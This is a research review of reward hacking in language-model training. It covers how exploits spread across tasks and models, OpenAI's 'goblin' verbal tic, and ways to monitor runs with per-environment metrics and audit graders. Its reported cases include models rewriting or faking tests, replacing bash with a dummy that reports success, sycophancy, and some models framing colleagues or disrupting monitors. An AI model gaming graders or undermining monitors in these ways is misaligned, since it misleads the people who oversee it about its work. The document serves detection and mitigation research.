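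The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Prime Intellect reports no repeat runs, and Deng and colleagues found that even identical settings can give different onset times. Onset differs by 19 steps between the two settings in which the task score improved, nearly as much as the 20 steps between the first row and the fourth. The two rewards also applied to the same response, so the experiment does not show that honest learning on one prompt suppresses an exploit on another.

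The same experiments suggest that a well-meant rule can strengthen an exploit. When Prime Intellect added a requirement to avoid the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the model adopted "silver" more readily. Many other words also contain a "v", so the requirement made the stated task harder and limited how much reward the model could earn from that task.

In a separate test, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus for using one word. When that word was "copper", its use rose from 0.31% of stories to half within 45 steps. When it was "Tuesday", its use rose from 0.16% to 47.7% after 100 steps. Rewarding "Tuesday" also made "iron" 20 percentage points more common, apparently because the model switched to a different style of story. Reinforcing an exploit can therefore also increase other behaviour that earns no reward.

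### Differences between model families

Models also differ in how readily they carry an exploit from one task to another. After EleutherAI fine-tuned them, GPT-OSS 20B used new types of exploit unprompted in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%, although both found them equally often when asked.

EleutherAI ran this comparison after failing to produce much cheating with reinforcement learning in 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. The researchers tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, and different mixtures of exploits. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked for exploits. In one run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that passed inadequate tests.

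The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalise a tendency to cheat across coding problems. The test design may also have contributed, because it included 26 exploit types, each with its own vulnerable grader. If the problems were evenly divided among them, any one exploit would work on only about 4% of the problems. According to the condition Li and colleagues derive, an exploit this narrow should not grow easily unless the model can distinguish the problems where it works.

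EleutherAI only fine-tuned GPT-OSS on examples. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that such fine-tuning causes more overlap between tasks than reinforcement learning does, so the 25% rate may overstate how far an exploit would spread in a reinforcement learning run.

Exploits can still spread between different tasks when training rewards them directly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit graders in one domain and tested it in others. Training it to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although that training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Because the model was meant to find exploits, these rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary run with one faulty environment.

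## Documented cases of exploits spreading from a small part of training

An exploit can reach prompts on which it never earned reward by at least three routes:

- Shared parameters: reinforcing an exploit on some prompts makes the same exploit more common on others, if the gradients are similar and too few prompts reject it.
- Reused outputs: a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, and some of that text contains the exploit.
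- A general habit of seeking reward: the model learns to look for whatever a grader will accept, and finds new exploits on new tasks.

A general habit also depends on shared parameters, but it spreads a tendency to exploit graders rather than a particular trick. Each route should produce different evidence. If an exploit spreads through shared parameters, it should become more common on unrewarded prompts during the same run. If it spreads through reused outputs, it should appear in a later model, and removing the affected text should prevent it. If a model has a general habit, it should exploit graders unlike those it trained on, using tricks that never earned it reward.

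### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that began in the training of one optional feature and lasted through several models. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

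With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and a second investigation found a pattern. Most of the goblins came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an option that added a system prompt asking the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Relative to other responses, the rate of mentions was:

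(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 78

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses, on average. The prompt probably explains some of this difference, since it asked for playful language.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to look for a cause in the training data. Codex compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Comparing outputs on the same task matters because, with a method such as GRPO, even a slight preference for creatures could determine which of several similar responses to a prompt was reinforced.

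OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. This is the best evidence in this case for shared parameters, because the Nerdy reward never scored responses without the prompt. For a rare word, an equal proportional rise means an equal change in log-probability, as one would expect if the gradients for goblins were similar with and without the prompt. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would have been a firmer test, but OpenAI describes no such run.

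A habit can also look more contained than it is when it grows by the same proportion everywhere. Suppose there are 78 mentions of goblins per 100,000 responses from the Nerdy personality and one per 100,000 other responses (illustrative numbers with the same ratio of 78). If Nerdy responses are 2.5% of the total and both rates grow tenfold, Nerdy responses still account for two-thirds of all mentions, so the habit still appears confined to one personality. Across all responses, there is still only about one mention in every 3,400.

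According to OpenAI, the goblins did not show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric, as some other bugs do. OpenAI found them through complaints from users and employees, and then by counting particular words. A few extra words in a small share of responses would barely change mean reward, KL divergence or entropy. However, OpenAI does not say how much of training used the Nerdy personality, and the 2.5% is a share of ChatGPT responses.

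### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI describes a loop through which reused outputs can strengthen a verbal tic:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain the tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the tic more readily.

Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to mention goblins, so any later reward for this tic has more examples to reinforce. The fine-tuning data may also lack the Nerdy prompt, in which case the model would learn to mention goblins in ordinary conversation.

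OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with both words. OpenAI found the same problem with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. As a stopgap, it added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of the creatures.

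These facts support the idea that the behavior spread through reused outputs, but they don't show how much those outputs contributed. GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the faulty reward, since its training began before OpenAI identified the problem. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have had to train comparable models, one with only the faulty reward and another with only the reused outputs.

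### Whether a verbal habit is a reward hack

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) includes the goblins as an example of reward hacking, which he defines as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. A commentary, *the goblins are the paperclips*, similarly treats the Nerdy reward as a narrow goal and the creature metaphors as the shortcut the model converged on.

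A stricter definition of reward hacking also requires the model to fail at the intended task, and many of the responses with goblins probably answered the question well. A creature metaphor is arguably a reasonable way to sound nerdy. OpenAI calls the habit a quirk and says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The audit does not settle whether the habit was a reward hack, because the outputs with creatures may have been more playful in other ways that deserved a higher score.

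The goblins are therefore a borderline case, but they can still show how a rewarded behaviour spreads. The main caveat is that a coding exploit would probably spread less easily, because a model can tamper with tests only where it has access to them, and many coding environments would reject the attempt. A model can mention a goblin in almost any reply, and few graders elsewhere in training would have penalised an occasional one.

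### From one system prompt to others

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the goblin habit in small models to study when behaviour learned under one system prompt appears under others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, flatter users, hack rewards or reason more briefly, using 15 system prompts for each behaviour, which produced 120 models. They then tested each model under its own training prompt and under others, excluding any prompt that asked for the behaviour.

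The table shows the rates for models they trained under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model | Behaviour | Same prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mentioning goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mentioning goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% |

Reward hacking spread completely to other prompts, and the goblins spread widely. A more distinctive training prompt confined both behaviours better. When the training prompt was Playful Mentor, the gap between it and the other prompts was 61.9 percentage points for goblins and 18.5 for reward hacking.

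Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes something specific to that prompt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from the default. Training under prompts that moved them further produced more confined behaviour, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The Nerdy prompt asked for an unusual style, which may help explain why most mentions of goblins stayed confined to it.

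Earlier training also affected how far a later behaviour spread. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. The earlier fine-tuning reduced the gap in sycophancy between the prompt used for sycophancy training and the remaining prompts from 20.7 points to 7.4. The effect varied in size between pairs of behaviours. This result suggests that reused outputs could strengthen the shared-parameters route, because fine-tuning in ordinary conversation can make behaviour later learned under a special prompt more likely to spread beyond it.

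These models all learned from examples, but Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the run_tests() loophole that Wong and colleagues had studied. Training used a single system prompt. Afterwards, the model hacked in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade hacking. Before training, it had not hacked under either prompt.

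Zhao and colleagues then added a KL penalty only to responses under the default prompt. It reduced hacking to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, including the training prompt, and preserved most of the improvement in accuracy. Restricting behaviour in one context therefore changed it in others, which supports the shared-parameters route. They suggest that the penalty made the exploit so rare that reinforcement learning had little chance to reward it. An ordinary KL penalty also prevented hacking, but accuracy improved much less.

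This experiment tested whether the exploit spread across instructions rather than across tasks, because the problems were all of the same kind and the model could use the same trick on each. The loophole was also present throughout training, so the result does not show that an exploit on a small fraction of prompts would spread as far.

### Cheating in a few fine-tuning examples

*Countdown-Code* gives the clearest evidence for the reused-outputs route. Each problem provides several numbers and a target, and the model must write an expression that uses every number once and equals the target. The model returns its solution with the file that tests it, so it can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the numbers or target. A separate program does an exact check of the solution against the original problem. A hack is any response that passes the model's copy of the test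 but fails this check.

The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning, without any examples of cheating. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though every problem had the same loophole.

The next experiments began with fine-tuning on solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it could not solve a problem. The researchers kept only the solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples, or roughly 190, were hacks. The filter could not remove them because they exploited the same test it used to select solutions.

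After this fine-tuning, models still hardly ever hacked. During reinforcement learning, however, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Both rates exceeded 96% in the final evaluation when the models always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 85% of cases.

Other models were less affected. Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero throughout, although it was trained on the same examples, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Comparisons by size are uncertain because the researchers updated all the weights of the smaller models but trained those with 7 or 8 billion parameters using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

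The researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the proportion of hacks to test whether the smaller models had simply seen too little cheating. The table gives the approximate hacking rates each model reached during reinforcement learning.

| Hacks in fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 10% or 20% | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

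Higher proportions also made hacking begin earlier. For Llama-3.2-3B, the proportion affected only the speed, since all three datasets eventually led to about the same rate of hacking.

The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. At 5%, the smaller dataset contained 100 hacks, about half as many as the original, yet Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate rose from below 20% to about 80%. The honest examples may also have had an effect, since a dataset that was 95% honest appears to have reduced hacking in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose rate was about 60% without any fine-tuning.

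To test whether the cheating examples caused the hacking, the researchers deleted every hack from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. The type of hack also suggests that the examples were the cause. When trained on them, the 7B model almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

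The tendency also appeared when the researchers tested three models on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems the models had not trained on. The table shows how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks.

| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Near zero | 17% |

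In this setting, the models mostly hard-coded answers to the visible tests, although they had trained mainly on rewriting the test. This change of method supports the idea that the exploits spread through a general habit, but both sets of problems used a similar prompt, with two files to edit and a statement that reward depended on passing the test. For Qwen3-8B, the hack rate was only 3% after fine-tuning, so most of the rise came from reinforcement learning. A language-model judge decided which solutions were hacks, but its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

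*Countdown-Code* shows that a small share of fine-tuning data can start a hack. It does not show whether a small share of reinforcement learning can, because every problem in that stage rewarded the exploit. Of the cases described here, only the goblin case had a faulty reward that applied to a limited part of reinforcement learning.

### Whether hacking becomes a general habit

Researchers first tested whether reward hacking generalises to new tasks in 2024, with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They built eight multiple-choice datasets in which the highest-scoring answer was the wrong one to give, such as one that agreed with a user's factual error, then trained on four and kept four for testing. In each of 15 rounds, the model gave five answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones.

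Hacking on the four test datasets became 2.6 times as common on average. The increase was largest (19 percentage points) on a task where a faulty test favoured bad code, and smallest (1 point) on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about itself. The model also reasoned more often about how a grader would score its answers, which suggests it had learned something broader than the individual tricks.

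In related experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of hacking instead of selecting its own best answers. Hacking on new datasets rose to between 1.3 and 2 times the better of two baselines. Fine-tuning on honest examples also increased hacking in most settings, so comparing only with the untrained model would have exaggerated the effect. In all these experiments, at least half of the training prompts were hackable, a far larger share than in a run with one faulty environment.

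*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (2025) also found that models fine-tuned on reward hacks went on to exploit new reward functions. Its dataset, School of Reward Hacks, contains 1,073 short conversations about harmless tasks. In each, the user states how the response will be scored and the assistant exploits that measure, for example by writing a poor answer that scores well on a simple metric. EleutherAI's comparison of GPT-OSS 20B with Qwen 3 32B suggests that this generalisation depends on the model.

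Reinforcement learning on larger models has produced more mixed results. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a diverse set of coding environments with flawed graders, without telling the models about the flaws. Both models learned to hack. When GPT-OSS 120b could not overwrite the tests in one environment, it replaced bash, the program that ran them, with a dummy that always reported success.

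The hacking extended to some environments outside the training set. Both models hacked more often on School of Reward Hacks, including its non-software tasks, and on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. In a new task about speeding up calculations, one model did much of the work in advance so that the timer would not count it, instead of using the exploit the researchers had expected.

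In other environments, the models were surprisingly bad at finding exploits. In a maze task, they could read the file containing the reward function, but they rarely looked for it. The few times they found it, they exploited it successfully. Often they tried one trick and then stopped. A strong general habit of exploiting rewards should have raised scores wherever they could be manipulated, so the researchers concluded that the models had mostly learned a set of reusable tricks. They also acknowledged that training might have been too short and that almost all of it involved software engineering.

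Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, later trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on a subset of these environments. Its hacking rate on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on the SWE-bench part, which uses bug reports from real repositories, and on School of Reward Hacks, where the result is hard to interpret because the model already hacked often.

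Khursheed and colleagues also tested versions of the model that had first learned a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to hack the coding tasks, but they hacked less than the ordinary model on School of Reward Hacks. Adding prompts that rewarded following the constitution to the same reinforcement learning run did not reduce the hacking. A model's general character can therefore limit some kinds of spread even when it doesn't prevent the exploit in the environments that reward it.

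Rogero summarises more direct evidence of reward-seeking from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Given conflicting instructions, o3 had to choose between what people wanted and what the grader would reward, and it increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. This suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking itself, but it does not show that an exploit in one small environment would be enough to do so.

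### Whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks might also become more willing to deceive people or sabotage their work. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces harmful behaviour that it did not directly teach. Anthropic reported this in Claude models that learned to hack coding environments used in the company's own training.

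In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. They trained Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, on programming problems with three known loopholes. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking and left the description out of the prompt.

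All four models learned to hack in most runs when the prompt described the loopholes. After training on the synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misbehaviour was much less consistent than hacking. The table shows the Olmo runs with synthetic documents, each with a different random seed. The average covers six evaluations, including tests of whether the model would frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system.

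| Run | Average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The highest average, for Olmo 7B with seed 1, comes mostly from the test about framing a colleague. Without that test, it would be 2.4%. As a baseline, Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more when it could hack. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its baseline also became slightly more misaligned.

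The synthetic documents may have caused some of the misbehaviour, since they raised the average misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. Learning to hack did not reliably make these models worse in other respects. When the documents were combined with prompts describing the loopholes, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but scored significantly lower on misalignment than its baseline.

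The experiments with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b found even less. After extensive hacking, both models scored close to zero on six evaluations from Anthropic's work. The only exception was that Kimi occasionally disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. Telling the models that reward hacking was evil while still rewarding it did not produce wider misbehaviour either. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered.

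Fine-tuning on examples of insecure code did produce emergent misalignment in both models, so they were capable of it. The researchers suggest that learning many different exploits may teach a model separate techniques, while repeating one or two may lead it to associate itself with cheating. Synthetic documents could also create that association by presenting reward hacking as a single trait. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and both settings in the AI Security Institute's work differed from the Kimi experiments in several ways.

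GPT-OSS 120b could cheat in much of its training and still show almost no change on tests of sabotage and deception. General misalignment tests are therefore a poor substitute for checking the tasks themselves when monitoring a training run.

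## Splitting training metrics by task and environment

To check individual tasks during a run, engineers need to know which task each rollout came from. If the training system saves one row per rollout, with its scores and a set of labels, they can calculate any metric for any labelled group, including groups they only think to check after something looks wrong. They can't do this if the system saves only one average per step.

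### What to record with each rollout

| Field | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Environment and task | An exploit may work in only one environment, or on only some of its tasks |
| Version of the environment and grader | A repair can change the reward even if the model stays the same |
| Source of the prompt | Tasks from one source often share a fault |
| Pass rate before training | Exploits take hold more easily on hard prompts |
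| System prompt and mode | A behaviour can be much more common under one prompt |
| Model version and update step | Engineers can find the update that a rollout affected |
| Score, advantage and filter decision | These determine what the algorithm reinforced |
| Full text, including commands | Someone will eventually have to read it |

The grader's version is easy to overlook. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes environments that developers can version separately from the training code, so the code's version does not identify the grader that scored a rollout. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes during their run, and in a run like that, many jumps in reward could come from fixes.

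Prompts should be labeled by difficulty before training. For its 7-billion-parameter model, *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes sampling eight rollouts per prompt from the starting model and dropping prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%. A laboratory that filters this way already has the labels and only needs to save them. Grouping prompts by their current pass rate instead would hide exploits. Suppose 100 hard prompts each have a pass rate of 10%, and the model learns to pass ten of them every time by cheating. The hard group's pass rate rises to 19% if the labels are fixed, but stays at 10% if they are updated, because the ten prompts move to the easy group.

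Some groups of prompts that can be tracked separately span several environments by design. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a low-effort mode in which the reward depends on both the correctness and the length of the response. This mode covered 2% of the reinforcement learning prompts at first and 1% later. Its prompts came from the same mathematics, science and, at first, coding sets as ordinary prompts, so separating the two in the metrics would require a label for the mode.

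The model version matters because many systems generate rollouts and update the model at the same time. In the system that *Olmo 3* describes, the machines that generate text load new weights without pausing generation, so one rollout can contain text from several versions of the model. A rollout can also wait in a queue before it is used in an update. Engineers can reconstruct the order of events if they save the model versions at the start and end of each rollout and the step of the update that used it.

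### What to calculate and how to display it

For each stratum, engineers can calculate the same metrics they already plot for the whole run, together with a few that are informative only at this level:

- the number of prompts and rollouts, and their share of the batch
- mean reward before and after filtering
- the share of groups in which every rollout passes, and the share in which every rollout fails
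- KL divergence, entropy and response length, averaged over responses
- counts of specific actions, such as editing a test file or searching the version history

Plotting every metric separately is practical when there are only a few tasks or environments. *PAC* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing training tasks, plots a training run as a grid with one row each for mathematics, code and logic. The columns show how often the system sampled the task, how much the model could still learn from it, and how quickly its reward was rising, all averaged over 50 steps. The grid shows whether a task's share of the batch grew because its reward was rising. The same grid for 200 environments would have 600 panels.

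Large runs therefore need summaries that highlight unusual strata, such as the largest change in any stratum between two windows of, say, 50 steps. In the example of 200 environments and 512 prompts per step, each environment contributes about 128 prompts to each window. If one environment's pass rate rises by 0.8 and no other rises by more than 0.05, the largest change is 0.8, while the average change is at most 0.054.

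Upper quantiles show whether a change affects several strata. With 200 environments, about ten lie above the 95th percentile of the changes, so a single exploited environment hardly moves it. A fault in a shared judge that affected twenty environments would make it jump. The maximum is useful alongside it because it can reveal a change in a single environment.

A ranked table then lists the strata with the largest changes. Engineers can produce separate rankings by environment, judge, prompt source, difficulty and system prompt, since an exploit may stand out in only one of these rankings. Some stratum always comes first, even when nothing is wrong, so an alarm also needs a threshold that accounts for chance.

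### Reward curves in published model reports

*Olmo 3* includes separate reward curves for mathematics, code and instruction following during the final training of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. All three rise, instruction following most steadily and code most slowly, and the paper cites this as a sign of smooth training. The curves rule out one domain's gains hiding another's collapse, but they are too coarse to expose an exploit in a single environment. The run used roughly equal amounts of data from these three domains and general chat. An environment that supplies 0.5% of such a batch supplies about 2% of its domain's data, so the exploit that raises the environment's pass rate by 0.8 would raise the domain's curve by only 0.016.

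The report also compares the mixed run with single-domain runs, which reached higher training reward but did not necessarily do better on later tests. In the run trained only on instruction following, better instruction-following scores came with worse scores on a chat benchmark. The report suggests that mixing domains may prevent some reward hacking. The mixed run may also have had lower training reward simply because it had seen fewer prompts from each domain by any given step.

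Other reports plot benchmark scores instead of reward. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) charts scores on a range of reasoning and agent benchmarks, which rise steadily over one run with many environments. Benchmarks usually have different graders from the training tasks, so these gains are better evidence of real learning than a rise in reward. But they would not reveal an exploit in an environment that no benchmark resembles. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that covers more than a dozen kinds of task, from using a terminal to safety, and benchmarks are unlikely to cover every environment in such a mixture.

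### When a stratum's reward jumps

A sudden rise in one environment's reward can mean that the model has learned to do the task or that it has learned to cheat. The shape of the curve is not enough to tell which, because legitimate learning can also be abrupt.

The model may also have learned something that applies only to the training tasks. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model in 1,516 environments. The model's pass rate on separate test tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and then stopped improving, while training reward kept rising. *LegoEnv* attributes the later rise in reward to the model fitting its training environments.

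An audit grader can separate these explanations if it scores a sample of the same rollouts. For stratum s at step t, the gap is:

gap(s, t) = average of (training grader's score − audit grader's score)

The average is over the sampled rollouts, and both scores must use the same scale. Rearranging the formula divides any change in reward into two parts:

change in training reward = change in audit reward + change in gap

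Honest learning raises the audit reward, and exploitation widens the gap. Memorising a correct answer would also raise the audit reward, so detecting memorisation requires new tasks. The next table shows part of a ranked display with illustrative numbers.

| Environment | Training reward | Audit reward | Change in training reward | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 0.20 → 0.98 | 0.19 → 0.05 | +0.78 | +0.92 |
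| Spreadsheets | 0.25 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.67 | +0.45 | +0.02 |
| Unit conversion | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.58 → 0.77 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Essays | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.41 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

The model has mostly learned the spreadsheet task and is cheating at bug fixing. Essays rank last by reward but second by the gap, so the table should be sortable by both.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If both graders give only 0 or 1, the gap is the share of rollouts that only the training grader accepts minus the share that only the audit grader accepts. When the training grader wrongly accepts 10% of rollouts and wrongly rejects another 10%, the gap is zero, so engineers should record the two shares separately.

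A random audit sample of 400 rollouts from the whole batch would contain about two from an environment with a 0.5% share. Auditing a fixed number from each environment avoids this, but the total to audit grows with the number of environments.

### Two experiments with audit graders

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exact audit grader. A set of rules allows or blocks an action by a software agent according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model explains each decision by citing the features behind it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features mattered in each case. The exact score rewards citing those features and penalises citing others.

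The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using either this score or a flawed substitute as the reward, and scored every rollout with the exact grader. The true score was 0.731 at the start of training. The table gives final scores on rules the model had not trained on.

| What the training grader checked | Its final score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0 |
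| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 | 0.273 |
| Whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 | 0.282 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.286 |

Neither the second nor the third grader penalises irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a chart of response length would not have shown the padding.

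The last grader produced the largest gap but no comparable exploit. Nearly every response already contained the right decision, so the grader's score reached 1.000 almost immediately. Scores within each group were then identical, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Most of the gap was there from the start, because the grader never checked the explanation. A widening gap is therefore better evidence of a growing exploit than a large gap is.

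The harm from the grader in the second row was positive in all ten replication runs and statistically clear in seven, but its size varied. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the padding model on 14 real public policies. It still padded its explanations, but the combined audit score hid this. An audit score can hide problems just as any other total can, so its components are worth plotting separately.

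Most tasks have no exact grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three strong language models as the audit grader for medical and science questions. Every 25 training iterations, the panel checked answers to 300 test prompts in each domain against the same written criteria that the training judge used.

They measured the errors among criteria that the model had only just begun to satisfy, according to the training judge:

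exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

The rate counts only new credits, which excludes errors that were already present, so it measures what training is currently adding. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. The score given by the weak judge kept rising until about the end of training, but on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

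Because all three judges must reject a criterion, the rate probably understates the problem. The panel can also share the training judge's faults. Even with the stronger training judge, judges using the written criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The criteria rewarded completeness, but the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise. An audit grader that uses the training grader's criteria cannot detect flaws in those criteria.

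Running three judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs none. They showed the model the criteria, sampled its answers, and calculated how much less likely it was to write those answers without the criteria. In every run, this difference shrank as the panel's reward rose (correlations between −0.91 and −0.97), and it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked. This measure can indicate when useful learning has stopped, but an average over 300 mixed prompts could still miss an exploit on a few of them.

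### Dating the start of an exploit

To test whether a monitor raises an alarm at the right time, researchers need runs in which they know when the exploit began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, a training setup for producing such runs. One language-model judge scores each response against a written rubric, which gives the clean score. Another looks for a particular feature and awards a bonus if it is present:

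training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 otherwise, so the gap between training reward and clean score is half the share of responses with the feature. The researchers tested biases towards four features: certain words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the researchers suspect the model rarely produced the feature.

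They dated the onset of hacking to the first step that met two conditions, after smoothing over five steps:

- The gap was at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
- At least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the high-scoring responses contained the feature, according to fixed text patterns.

The gap shows that the bonus adds to reward, and the text patterns confirm that the intended shortcut is common among the highest-scoring responses. The researchers found the onset step under each of the 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most frequent step as the onset, and reported the earliest and latest as a range. The table also includes the odds ratio for each bias and an estimate from the detection agent they built.

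| Dataset | Bias | Onset | Range | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 482 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 132 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 454 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 86 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 75 |

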